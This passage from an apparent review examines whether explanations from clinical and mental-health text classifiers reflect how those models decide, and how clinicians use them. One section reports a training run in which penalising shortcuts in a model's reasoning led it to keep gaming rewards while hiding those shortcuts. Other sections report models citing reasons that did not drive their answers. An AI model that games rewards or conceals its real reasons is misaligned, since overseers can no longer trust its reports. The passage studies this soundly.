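The ten questions have the best average, but only because of the credit task, which uses financial records rewritten as text. On that task, the language model alone labelled about four in five applicants as risky and did barely better than chance. On the two tasks with real text, the language model alone averages 64.2% and the ten questions average 61.2%. The lead on emotions is also uncertain, because each test used only 100 texts and 2.3 points is about two texts. A stronger language model would probably do better on its own, but it would also answer the ten questions more accurately, so the gap could move in either direction.

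## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a classification in ordinary sentences. For "Hi, me again. I feel hopeless and I can't sleep", it might write that the patient expresses hopelessness and reports insomnia, two common signs of depression. This is easier to read than a heatmap or a list of scores. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, and how closely the explanation reflects the decision depends partly on how the developer obtained it.

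### Three ways to obtain written reasons

Language models write one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Many developers ask for the label and the reasons in a single answer. If the reasons come first, they can influence the label. However, the model can still use the whole message when it writes the label, so it could give hopelessness and sleep as reasons and then base the label on "me again". If the label comes first, the reasons cannot have influenced it.

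A developer can test reasons that a model writes before its label by altering them and checking whether the label changes. *PIFU* (Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang) cites an experiment by Lanham and others in which corrupted explanations changed a model's prediction, so written reasons can affect what a model predicts. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that such reasons can misrepresent why a model chose its answer. Both can be true, because a model may use the reasons it writes along with others it leaves out.

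A developer can also ask a language model to explain a label that has already been assigned. The model receives the message and the label and writes an explanation that fits both. The explanation may well name words that mattered, especially if the same model produced the label, but nothing in the procedure requires it to. The developer can check by supplying the opposite label and asking again. If the explanation for "no risk" is as convincing as the one for "at risk", then a convincing explanation of the original label is weak evidence of how that label was produced.

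In the third arrangement, a separate classifier chooses the label, an attribution method such as SHAP scores the words, and a language model turns the scores into prose. The language model takes no part in choosing the label, so only the scores connect its text to that decision. The text will mislead if the scores do not reflect how the classifier chose the label, if the software omits some of them, or if the language model misreports what it receives.

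### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on the clinical concepts they cited. They gave six language models 150 questions from a collection based on the US medical licensing examination, each describing a patient and offering five possible answers. They prompted the models for step-by-step reasoning, key clinical concepts, an answer and a confidence score. The researchers then removed mentions of one cited concept from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as driving the answer if the answer changed.

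In one case, a newborn had a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed great vessel of the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, and cited the facial features and the heart defect among its reasons. It gave the same answer when the case description omitted the facial features, but chose a different one when the description omitted the heart defect.

Over all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts drove the answer. The table gives the results for each model.

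| Model | Correct answers | Same answer when asked repeatedly | Cited concepts that drove the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 96% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 91% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 82% | 92% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 92% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 83% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 73% | 28% |

Symptoms were the least faithful type of concept. Of the 156 symptoms, 19.2% drove the answer, compared with 31.8% of the 170 anatomical concepts. The figure for diseases was 21.2%, and its difference from symptoms is too small to mean much. The sorting of concepts is also rough. In the newborn's case, "DiGeorge syndrome" counted as a concept that drove the answer, although it is the model's own diagnosis and does not appear in the paper's summary of the case.

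The result for symptoms matters for mental health because an explanation of a depression label consists almost entirely of symptoms. But the models may have used some of the four-fifths of cited symptoms whose removal did not change their answers. The test removes one concept at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it can miss a symptom that the model used if others point to the same diagnosis. It also counts only changed answers, so a deletion that cut the model's probability for its answer from 0.95 to 0.55 could count as having no effect. Removing all the cited concepts together would better test the explanation as a whole, and Bolla and colleagues suggest this for future work.

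Random variation could bias the result in the other direction. When OpenBioLLM answered the same unaltered question ten times, an average of 73% of its answers agreed. Two runs would therefore differ at least 27% of the time, almost exactly as often as its answer changed after a deletion. If the deletion runs varied as much, most of the changes for this model could be due to chance. Chance would explain far fewer of MedGemma's changes. Comparing each deletion with a run with nothing deleted would have shown how much of the 23.3% was due to the deletions.

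The questions were exam cases, not patients' notes or messages, and the models tested did not include the most capable of 2026. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a particular suicide-risk system would behave. They do show that a concept the model cites may have had no effect on its answer, even when the answer is right.

### Why accuracy, consistency and fluency do not show faithfulness

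Bolla and colleagues found that 21.2% of the concepts models cited for correct answers drove the answer, compared with 39.8% for incorrect ones. They suggest that models reach many correct answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards with plausible clinical language. That would fit the results, but the difference could also come from how difficult the cases are. A typical case contains many clues to the right answer, so removing one rarely changes the model's answer. In a difficult case, two answers may be nearly tied, and almost any deletion could change which one the model gives.

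A classifier's accuracy is a poor sign of whether its explanation is faithful. If patients in crisis write "me again" more often than others do, a classifier that relies on those words will often be right, whether or not its explanation mentions them.

Consistent answers are not evidence of a faithful explanation either, because a model that relies on a shortcut can use it every time. The more consistently a model answered a question, the smaller the share of its cited concepts that influenced the answer tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.47). On the questions that MiniMax-M2.5 answered most consistently, only about 4% of the cited concepts influenced the answer. Part of this correlation probably comes from the random variation described above, because unstable answers change more often after a deletion whether or not the deleted concept mattered. The correlation therefore doesn't show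 that inconsistent models give more faithful explanations.

The explanations were less consistent than the answers. MedGemma gave the same answer in 96% of runs, but its lists of key concepts from different runs had an average overlap of only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Some of the low overlap may be due to wording, if the software counted "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts. MedGemma's full written reasoning was much more similar from run to run, at 0.84 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their concept lists had an average overlap of only 0.09, so a matching label from a second model does not necessarily support the first model's reasons.

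Rewording a question could also change the answer. OpenBioLLM gave the same answer for only about half of the rewordings, and MedGemma did so for about 90%. When the wording of a message affects its label, an explanation that lists only symptoms leaves out part of the reason for the label.

Bolla and colleagues include fluency among the unreliable signs, but they did not measure it. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (Bolegave and Bhattacharya, 2025) provides some evidence that it is unreliable. They had GPT-4.1 rate explanations of depression labels for coherence, which covered clarity, structure and how well the explanation interpreted the post. Every combination of model and prompt averaged between 4.93 and 4.99 out of 5, although the explanations differed considerably in how much of the experts' evidence they included. GPT-4.1 had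 also written some of the explanations it rated. Language models learn to produce fluent text on any subject, so readers cannot use fluency to tell a true account of a decision from an invented one.

### Agreement with experts on depression posts

Bolegave and Bhattacharya's main contribution is a collection of 1,017 social media posts. Mental health professionals marked the passages that expressed depression and chose the symptoms present from a list of 12. The average post had 2.4 symptoms, and more than half of the posts mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether each post showed signs of depression and to explain why.

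Besides coherence, the evaluation scored the explanations on two measures that use the experts' annotations. Span recall, the share of the experts' passages that appear in the explanation, ranged from 0.454 to 0.618. Symptom F1, which measures how well the symptoms named in the explanation match the experts' list, ranged from 0.546 to 0.626.

A post by someone who could "barely function" and went days without eating shows how the scoring works. The experts chose five symptoms: appetite changes, worthlessness, difficulty concentrating, suicidal thoughts and hopelessness. GPT-4.1 named six, including four of the experts' five, for a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. Its explanation cited the remark about barely functioning as support for both extra symptoms, fatigue and loss of pleasure. A model can evidently use the same passage to support more than one symptom, so a matching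 quotation is weak evidence that the model identified the symptom from that passage.

Span recall measures only plausibility, as the overlap scores for heatmaps do, although Bolegave and Bhattacharya call it a measure of faithfulness. Extra quotations do not lower the score, so an explanation that copied out the whole post would score 1. In the published examples, GPT-4.1's conclusion that the post shows signs of depression comes before any reasons, so the written reasons cannot have produced it.

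Adding symptom definitions and four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's symptom F1 from 0.546 to 0.587 but lowered its span recall from 0.618 to 0.578. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led the model to write in a particular style rather than list every relevant passage. A developer could therefore change the reasons a clinician reads by changing the examples in the prompt.

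Priyadarshana and colleagues designed a study in which twelve psychologists and psychiatrists would assess 200 explanations that two small language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, wrote for posts about depression and anxiety. The clinicians would score each explanation from 1 to 5 for consistency with the post, reliability of the evidence and professionalism, and add comments of up to 100 words. The paper gives formulas for combining the scores but reports no ratings.

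The ratings would measure plausibility too. A clinician can catch some errors by comparing an explanation with the post. For example, one sample explanation refers to the writer's "repeated emphasis" on overthinking, although the post mentions it once. But the clinician cannot tell from the post whether the word "overthinking" affected the label. The prompt makes the word's effect even harder to determine, because it introduces the explanations of its example posts with "This example shows signs of depression because…". The model therefore starts from a conclusion and generates reasons for it, much as it would if asked for reasons after the label.

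Priyadarshana and colleagues propose a test of faithfulness that does not use the ratings. It compares a classifier's attribution scores with and without the explanation added to the input, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the scores change by more than a set amount. This would show whether the explanation disturbs the classifier, but a bland sentence unrelated to the decision might barely change the scores and pass.

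### Turning attribution scores into prose

*Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation* (Preiss and Chen, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarises phrases that influenced a classifier's predictions. Preiss and Chen built it for a public competition in which teams had to find evidence for the suicide-risk levels that experts had assigned to Reddit users. The classifier sorted posts into four risk levels, from none to severe. SHAP identified the phrases that pushed a post towards a level, and Mistral-7B summarised them under five headings, including emotions and social support.

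The classifier was right 51% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of posts at each level, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Although the classifier was wrong on about half the posts, a summary could still read like a good argument for the expert's label.

The software also dropped many phrases before passing the rest to the language model. It removed any phrase with fewer than two words outside a standard list of common words such as "the" and "me". It then kept the longest remaining phrases, up to a limit. The paper's abstract says that the summaries use the phrases with the highest SHAP values, but the method described in the paper selects phrases by length.

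This selection could hide a fault that an explanation ought to reveal. Suppose the classifier relied on "me again" in the invented message, and SHAP correctly gave that phrase the highest score. Both words are on the list of common words, so the filter would remove the phrase. Mistral would receive only the remaining text, perhaps "I feel hopeless", and could summarize it accurately while omitting the main reason for the result.

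The instructions to the language model had a similar effect because they required one sentence under each heading about signs of "depressed or suicidal thoughts". The model therefore had to write something about social support even if no phrase mentioned it. A phrase that had lowered the predicted risk did not fit naturally into a summary of such signs.

Preiss and Chen checked the results by hand. They judged most of the summaries good and 88% of the 136 highlighted phrases they examined acceptable. They counted another 6% as errors because the phrases did not seem relevant to suicide risk. These judgements again concern plausibility. The irrelevant phrases may have been the most useful to a developer, because they could show that the classifier relied on something it should not have.

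*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) tested this kind of system much more thoroughly, though on scans and test results instead of text. The classifier predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Kamalov hid some of each patient's results, had four language models write reports from the attribution scores, and then restored the results to see how the prediction changed. This let Kamalov separate errors in the scores from errors in the writing.

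On average, 12% to 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results were hidden, because the software had filled the gaps with substitute values and then scored those values. The language models added further errors. When the models with downloadable weights described the influence of a result that was present, their descriptions matched the scores 86% to 88% of the time. With an unrestricted prompt, their explanations noted missing tests in only 48% of cases. Listing the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%.

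The language models' statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right in 27% to 41% of cases. Kamalov then had software check each of these statements against the classifier and return the wrong ones for correction. Accuracy rose to 69% for the models with downloadable weights and to 99.9% for a commercial model. The checks did not improve the models' statements about whether a result had raised or lowered the risk.

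A text classifier also misses information when it cuts off a long note, such as a medication list at the end. A language model that receives only the highest-scoring words cannot detect this omission. The developer would have to state in the prompt that the classifier never processed the list, and Kamalov's results suggest that some reports would still leave this out.

Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) are more optimistic. In *From Explainability to Action*, they argue that SHAP and LIME already give technically faithful results, and that clinicians need those results translated into clinical language. They describe a suicide risk system that turns SHAP results from clinical notes into a narrative organised around a standard risk assessment. Such a narrative may well save a psychiatrist time, but it cannot be more faithful than the scores it starts from. SHAP can give two models the same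 scores even when they respond in opposite ways to the same deletion. A smooth paragraph also hides signs of trouble that a heatmap might show, such as a high score on a punctuation mark.

### When training penalises the written reasons

Training a model to write better reasons can also make its stated reasons less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

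Cheng (2026) quotes the results in a series of forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, but the evidence comes from only two runs.

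The experiment had nothing to do with medicine, but developers of clinical systems could easily create the same incentive. Suppose a team trains a depression classifier to write explanations that psychiatrists rate highly. Psychiatrists would give a low rating to "I flagged this message because it contains 'me again'" and a high one to a sentence about hopelessness and sleep. Training would then reward the second explanation even if the classifier still used "me again", so the ratings would improve while the developer lost the clearest sign of the fault.

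Even before the penalty had taken effect, the model in Google's experiment left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. The absence of a reason from an explanation therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use it, and it is even weaker evidence after training with such a penalty. A clinician can check whether a quoted phrase is in the message and whether it supports the stated symptom, which may be reason enough to call the patient. Someone has to delete "me again" and rerun the model to find out whether the phrase affected the flag, even if the explanation never mentions it.

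## What clinicians ask an explanation to show

Clinicians who compare highlighted words with other kinds of explanation usually rate the highlights low. They prefer named symptoms, short summaries in ordinary sentences and some indication of how certain the prediction is. The evidence comes from small studies, most of which recorded what clinicians said they liked or trusted and did not test whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

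### Seven ways to explain a psychosis-risk flag

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the most detailed comparison on mental health text. Its classifier is designed to identify people at clinical high risk of psychosis, who have weaker forms of symptoms such as hearing voices and may later develop a psychotic disorder. The data were 943 transcripts of a standard interview with 581 people aged 12 to 30, from 24 sites. The interview covers 15 groups of symptoms in a fixed order.

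The software first cuts each transcript into those 15 parts by matching the interviewer's questions. A language model, Mistral-7B, then summarizes each part in the third person. A BERT classifier labels each summary as high-risk or healthy, and the majority label becomes the result for the whole interview. SHAP assigns scores to the words.

The classifier was right for about 91% of test interviews, but a program that flagged everyone would have been right for about 84%, because that share of the data came from high-risk people. The gain in specificity is more convincing. One version correctly cleared 81% of healthy people, compared with 40% when it processed transcripts without the division and the summaries.

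Twenty-eight psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and trained research assistants then rated seven explanation formats from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of the highest-scoring words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom groups | 3.71 |
| Narrative about one symptom group | 4.08 |
| Narratives about several symptom groups | 4.21 |
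| Highest-scoring sentences | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The four highest-rated formats did not differ significantly from one another, but each scored significantly higher than the word chart and the heatmap. The symptom chart with a narrative was rated highest, but a few extracted sentences did about as well and are simpler to produce. In written comments, six of 20 experts favoured a graph with text, and four asked for something shorter, such as dot points. Three wanted a table of symptoms, and one of them asked for each symptom's tenacity, distress, interference and frequency, which is how clinicians already rate symptoms.

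Fong and colleagues developed the preferred formats in consultation with clinicians, while the two word formats were standard, unadapted SHAP displays. The questionnaire also described the classifier as "very exciting" and invited respondents to join the paper as clinical advisors. This may have raised the ratings for the new formats, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly two points on a five-point scale.

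### From the patient's words to the narrative

The SHAP scores in CHiRPE apply to Mistral's summaries, not to what the patient said. For one interviewee, the highest-scoring sentence begins "They admit to constantly dwelling on past problems". The classifier may have responded to "admit", a word that Mistral probably chose. One expert wrote that it was unclear whether the system had received "a full transcript or only the case summary", which is a good question to ask of any such display.

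To produce the narratives, another language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrites the highest-scoring sentence along with its neighbours, then picks a quotation from the transcript to illustrate the symptom. The quotation helps a clinician judge whether the symptom is present, but the classifier never processed it. An automated check found that 6.76% of the statements in the narratives contradicted their source. Fong and colleagues call this a faithfulness check, but it compares the narratives with their source and does not test what the classifier used.

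The voting step causes a further mismatch. A persuasive narrative about guilt explains only one of roughly 15 votes, and the patient might have been flagged without that vote. The symptom chart covers every group, but its bars show average SHAP scores, and each vote counts equally regardless of bar length.

The classifier could also have learned from the interviewer's questions. Mistral's instructions were to include them, and Watawana and colleagues showed that depression classifiers can rely on such questions. If interviewers ask more follow-up questions when they suspect a symptom, the classifier could use those questions, and the result would still appear in the chart as "suspiciousness".

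The expert ratings in Fong and colleagues' study measure plausibility, because the experts made no decisions with the explanations and the study did not test whether removing the top-ranked symptom groups changed the result. The ratings are good evidence that clinicians find isolated words hard to use, but they cannot show that a symptom chart describes the model more accurately than a heatmap.

### Uncertainty, counter-evidence and missing text

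In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy clinic in Denmark. During the interviews, the psychologists used a model that recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The model uses questionnaire answers and background details rather than text, but its display included several things that heatmaps lack.

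One was the model's uncertainty. The software ran the model 100 times for each patient, switching off a random 5% of the network each time, and plotted the spread of probabilities for each treatment. The psychologists confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but understood the plots. One psychologist said that if the plots for two treatments overlapped too much, the team should review the case.

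The display also showed the reasons for and against a treatment side by side. Many of these reasons were questionnaire scores that resembled the totals psychologists use every day, because the developers had built the model to calculate such scores as an intermediate step. For an invented patient with a fear of bridges, the usual totals were all low, and several psychologists overlooked his answer that he had a phobia until the explanation drew their attention to it.

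All five saw the model's lack of free text as a serious limitation. One explained that the scores can look like a clear case of depression until the applicant's own words show that the clinic cannot help. The uncertainty plot would not reveal this problem, because all 100 runs could give nearly the same probability when the model never received the sentence that would decide the case.

The psychologists were willing to let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but not to let it diagnose anyone or turn applicants away. They also wanted assurance that it accounted for suicide risk, and evidence of its accuracy, which they had not been shown.

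One psychologist trusted the model more "because I agree with it", then added that they might both be wrong. This worry was sensible because the developers had trained the model on treatments that psychologists at the same clinic had chosen, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right.

### An alarm with a reason

Clinicians at a Dutch mental health institution asked for explanations before they had a working tool. Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues (*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, 2026) followed the team that built an algorithm to predict suicide incidents among hospital patients within the next month. The algorithm used the records of 5,044 patients, including the emotional tone of staff's daily notes.

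The algorithm predicted well but was too complex to interpret directly. The clinicians said they needed to know why a patient's risk was high to trust the result, account for their decisions and plan treatment. The team summed up the aim as "Not only: alarm! But also: alarm, for this reason". It planned to design a display with clinicians. The algorithm is not yet in use, so there is no evidence about which reasons would help.

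Some of the reasons could mislead even if the explanation were faithful. The records did not include the quality of the patient's relationship with the therapist, so the team used the number of primary practitioners during the hospital stay instead. A clinician who saw "therapeutic relationship" listed as a reason might look for a conflict when the patient's practitioner had gone on leave.

### Displays that clinicians found hard to use

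A more detailed explanation is not always easier to use. In *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech*, Feng and Chaspari asked ten graduate students, mostly doctoral students in clinical psychology, to judge four recorded interviews. One group had only the recording and subtitles. Another also saw the model's probability of depression. The third saw the probability, the contribution of each utterance, and a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's energy at each pitch over time) with the influential regions marked.

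The group with explanations reported the lowest workload, but found the system more complex than the group with only the probability did. It also reported more trust than that group at the end, but less in the ratings after each recording. Each group had three or four people and the study included no significance tests, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

Several students could not use the spectrogram, and one said she would need "so much knowledge to understand that". She also noticed that the model gave a probability of about 0.65 while the speaker was discussing something positive. The model scored blocks of 21 utterances, so the number may have reflected something else in the block. Other students wanted to know which part of the conversation a probability referred to.

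In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with the help of a transformer. They rated the usefulness of its attention highlights on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 1.57 to 2.58, depending on the display and the type of article. The experts rated coloured backgrounds higher than bars under the words, although people can compare bar lengths more precisely. Their average rating for the model's predicted probability was above 4.

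The articles were not patient records. The classifier was also unusually good, with an average F1 of 0.97, so its probability was a reliable hint about the right answer. Clinicians should not give the same weight to a probability from a depression classifier unless tests on similar patients support doing so.

### Two explanations of the same alert

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, but this may bother clinicians less than it bothers researchers. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in intensive care in Australia, and showed them alerts from a model that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. The model uses vital signs and other record data, not notes.

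For each alert, each of two post-hoc methods listed the three factors that had contributed most to it. In one case, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. In another case, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The model's prediction was correct in both cases.

The clinicians were not very concerned by the differences. Twelve of the 14 said they would treat an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great".

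Their tolerance makes sense in intensive care, where a nurse can measure the patient's breathing at the bedside. A psychiatrist who receives a flag about a patient at home has fewer ways to check it, and the stated reasons may influence what she asks on the phone. The study also used only correct alerts. In practice, clinicians do not know in advance which alerts are correct, and the explanation is supposed to help them find out.

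The clinicians also judged explanations by how well the explanations matched their own reasoning. Twelve said that such agreement increased their trust, and one doctor preferred one of the two methods because "it fits with my ground truth". That preference favours the more plausible method, whether or not it is the more faithful one. Most products would show only one explanation, so a clinician would not see that another method gave a different one.

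### Which methods can meet the requests

Clinicians ask explanations to show symptoms instead of isolated words. A model that scores symptoms before it reaches a decision can show them directly. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), a review, describes networks that extract features matching the PHQ-9 questions. SHAP can produce symptom scores if the software has already sorted the text by symptom, as in CHiRPE, but a high score for the part about sleep doesn't prove that the model detected insomnia. On unsorted text, attention weights, LIME and SHAP score only words or phrases. A language model can name symptoms for any text, but it may include symptoms that played no part in the classifier's result.

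**Quotation in context.** Any method that scores words can help clinicians see a quotation in context if the software displays the whole sentence around the highest scores. They need the context because notes contain phrases such as "not feeling suicidal" and template questions such as "has the patient expressed suicidality today?". The Dutch team's attempt to find unreported suicide incidents in staff notes failed because of such text. Only a model that classifies from the selected passage alone guarantees that the classifier used nothing else. Systems that retrieve passages from a transcript before making a prediction come close if they withhold the rest of the transcript from the classifier. A quotation chosen after the prediction, as in CHiRPE's narratives, can be evidence of the symptom but doesn't show how the model made its prediction.

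Clinicians ask for **evidence against a prediction as well as for it**. Leave-one-out, LIME, SHAP, gradient times input and logistic regression weights can show both because their scores can be positive or negative. Attention weights, attention rollout and AttInGrad cannot. The display can also leave out evidence against the prediction. CHiRPE's symptom chart shows both directions, but CHiRPE extracts only the sentences that pushed towards high risk. A language model will often write a one-sided account if the prompt asks for signs of illness.

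Six of the 14 intensive-care clinicians asked to see how certain a prediction was or how it might be biased. A word score does not show how certain a prediction is, so that information has to come from the model or from tests of it. Developers can check that the probabilities are well calibrated, or run the model repeatedly as Kelly and colleagues did. None of the displays in these studies showed how much the explanation itself might vary.

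**Missing inputs.** Attribution methods cannot reveal a missing medication list or a letter the model did not process, so the developer has to state such gaps on the screen. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* cites the view that an explanation should cover which features were and were not considered. A short points score makes this easy because a clinician can read its full list of inputs. With an encoder, the developer can at least state which documents it processed and where it truncated them.

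Showing **performance on similar patients** requires test results for patients of the same age group, language or type of clinic. An explanation of a single case cannot supply this, and results for small groups may be too uncertain to help. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) describes a study in which pathologists wanted to know what data a tool had learned from and how cautious its decisions were. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* quotes a clinician asking about a cut-off, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Answering that means describing how the developers weighed missed cases against false alarms.

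### Validation before explanation

Some researchers conclude that clinicians should rely on evidence that a model works rather than on explanations of individual results. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. Clinicians cannot tell whether a given explanation is sound, so they fall back on intuition. The researchers recommend thorough validation in many populations, including checks that the system improves patients' health and does not disadvantage marginalised groups.

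The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, describes auditing and monitoring as the proper uses of explanations. An auditor can look for patterns over thousands of results, where errors in single explanations matter less. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* says that regulators who require black-box models to be explainable must, for now, accept post-hoc explanations.

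Some clinicians would accept validation in place of an explanation. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of software that interprets heart tracings, most said they did not particularly need to know how an algorithm reached its result if its accuracy was high. One said that in practice "I actually want to know less". Others want reasons in some situations. Nine of the 20 clinicians in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* said a rationale would give them more confidence in a recommendation, especially an unfamiliar one. A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open the explanation only if they disagreed with the risk score. That saves time, but the clinician would not check the explanation when they and the model make the same mistake.

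Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They agree that every medical model needs rigorous testing, but argue that explanations can also help developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. An explanation can also show a doctor that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless when she finds it worrying, which gives her a reason to overrule the model. They add that people misuse p-values too, and that the remedy is to train people rather than give up on statistics.

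Cinà and colleagues' reply to the problem of individual cases depends on the type of data. When a method highlights part of a scan, a doctor may recognise a kidney without knowing whether the model detected one. They argue that records are different, because a glucose level has a clear meaning that a doctor can assess. This argument works well for the questionnaire scores in the Danish study but less well for text, because an encoder mixes context into each token. Like the doctor looking at the scan, a clinician who sees a high score on "sleep" may recognise the word without knowing what the model detected.

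Validation can also miss faults in classifiers of mental health text. The depression classifiers that relied on the interviewer's questions did well on held-out interviews because those interviews contained the same questions. Only testing in a clinic with different interviewers, or examining what the models used, would have exposed the fault. This is a reason to give explanations to developers and auditors, which Ghassemi and colleagues already accept, but not necessarily to the clinician reviewing a flag.

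Experiments can help determine whether a clinician should see an explanation. The September 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends giving clinicians the same predictions with and without explanations, and measuring how often they accept correct advice, reject wrong advice and notice errors.

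## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

Explanations often change how much clinicians trust a model, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject its wrong outputs. In one large experiment, written explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong outputs. Most of the useful experiments concern prescribing, intensive care and skin disease, so conclusions about mental health text are partly inferred from other fields.

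### Why reported trust is the wrong measure

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians often ask only whether the explanations increase trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read explanations of a heart-rhythm classifier's results, and 11 agreed that the report "increases trust". *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* reports a trust score of 100%, although 20% of the experts trusted the model fully and 80% trusted it conditionally. Neither result shows whether the experts would have noticed a wrong diagnosis.

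Suppose a model sorts 100 messages into "crisis" and "no crisis" and gets 80 right. Without an explanation, a clinician accepts 70% of the right outputs and 70% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, she accepts 85% of each, which adds 12 right outputs and 3 wrong ones. She would report more trust, but she is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The last column of the table shows a more useful explanation, which leads her to accept 85% of the right outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones.

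| | No explanation | Explanation that raises all agreement | Explanation that helps her spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 | 68 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 | 8 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 0 points | 0 points | 45 points |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 62 | 71 | 80 |

The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs measures appropriate reliance. The number of correct decisions is a poor substitute. It rises from 62 to 71 in the second column only because the clinician agrees more often with a model that is usually right. A clinician who accepted every output without reading the messages would make 80 correct decisions, as many as the clinician in the last column, but would accept all 20 wrong outputs, compared with 8 in that column. Experiments therefore have to report results for right and wrong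 outputs separately.

More agreement also helps less when most flags are false alarms, as they are at a low threshold. If 5 of every 100 flags are real crises, clinicians who agree with 85% of flags instead of 70% act on about 14 more false alarms and, on average, 0.75 more real crises. If one missed crisis is as bad as 20 false alarms, as Cerebral's team decided, the benefit and the harm almost cancel out.

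### Suicidal thoughts in typed text

Boamente is a Brazilian system that collects what patients type on their phones and uses a language model to look for suicidal thoughts. *Effect of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Trust of Mental Health Professionals* (de Oliveira, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports an exploratory experiment on what affects trust in Boamente among the kind of mental health professionals who would use it. This is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors in mental health classifiers.

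The professionals were more critical of the model's predictions when they saw explanations, and trusted the system too much without them. The quality of the explanations and the misclassifications that the professionals reported also affected their trust. Their professional background, their knowledge of AI and computing, and an educational intervention had no statistically significant effect.

The result is encouraging because a common fear is that explanations make people less critical. But the study measured trust, not how many correct and incorrect classifications the professionals accepted. A more critical professional may reject more correct classifications as well as more errors. If agreement in the example above fell from 85% to 70% for correct and incorrect classifications alike, the clinician would catch 3 more errors but also reject 12 more correct classifications, including some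 of messages from patients in crisis.

Professionals who use Boamente may also have less information than a clinician who can read the message. *Explorando Métodos de Aprendizado Semi-supervisionado e Inteligência Artificial Generativa* (Azevedo, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the same researchers, reports that the system permanently deletes each text after analysing it. Professionals see only the classifications, on a dashboard. An explanation that quoted the text would give them something to check, but it would also weaken the protection that deletion gives patients.

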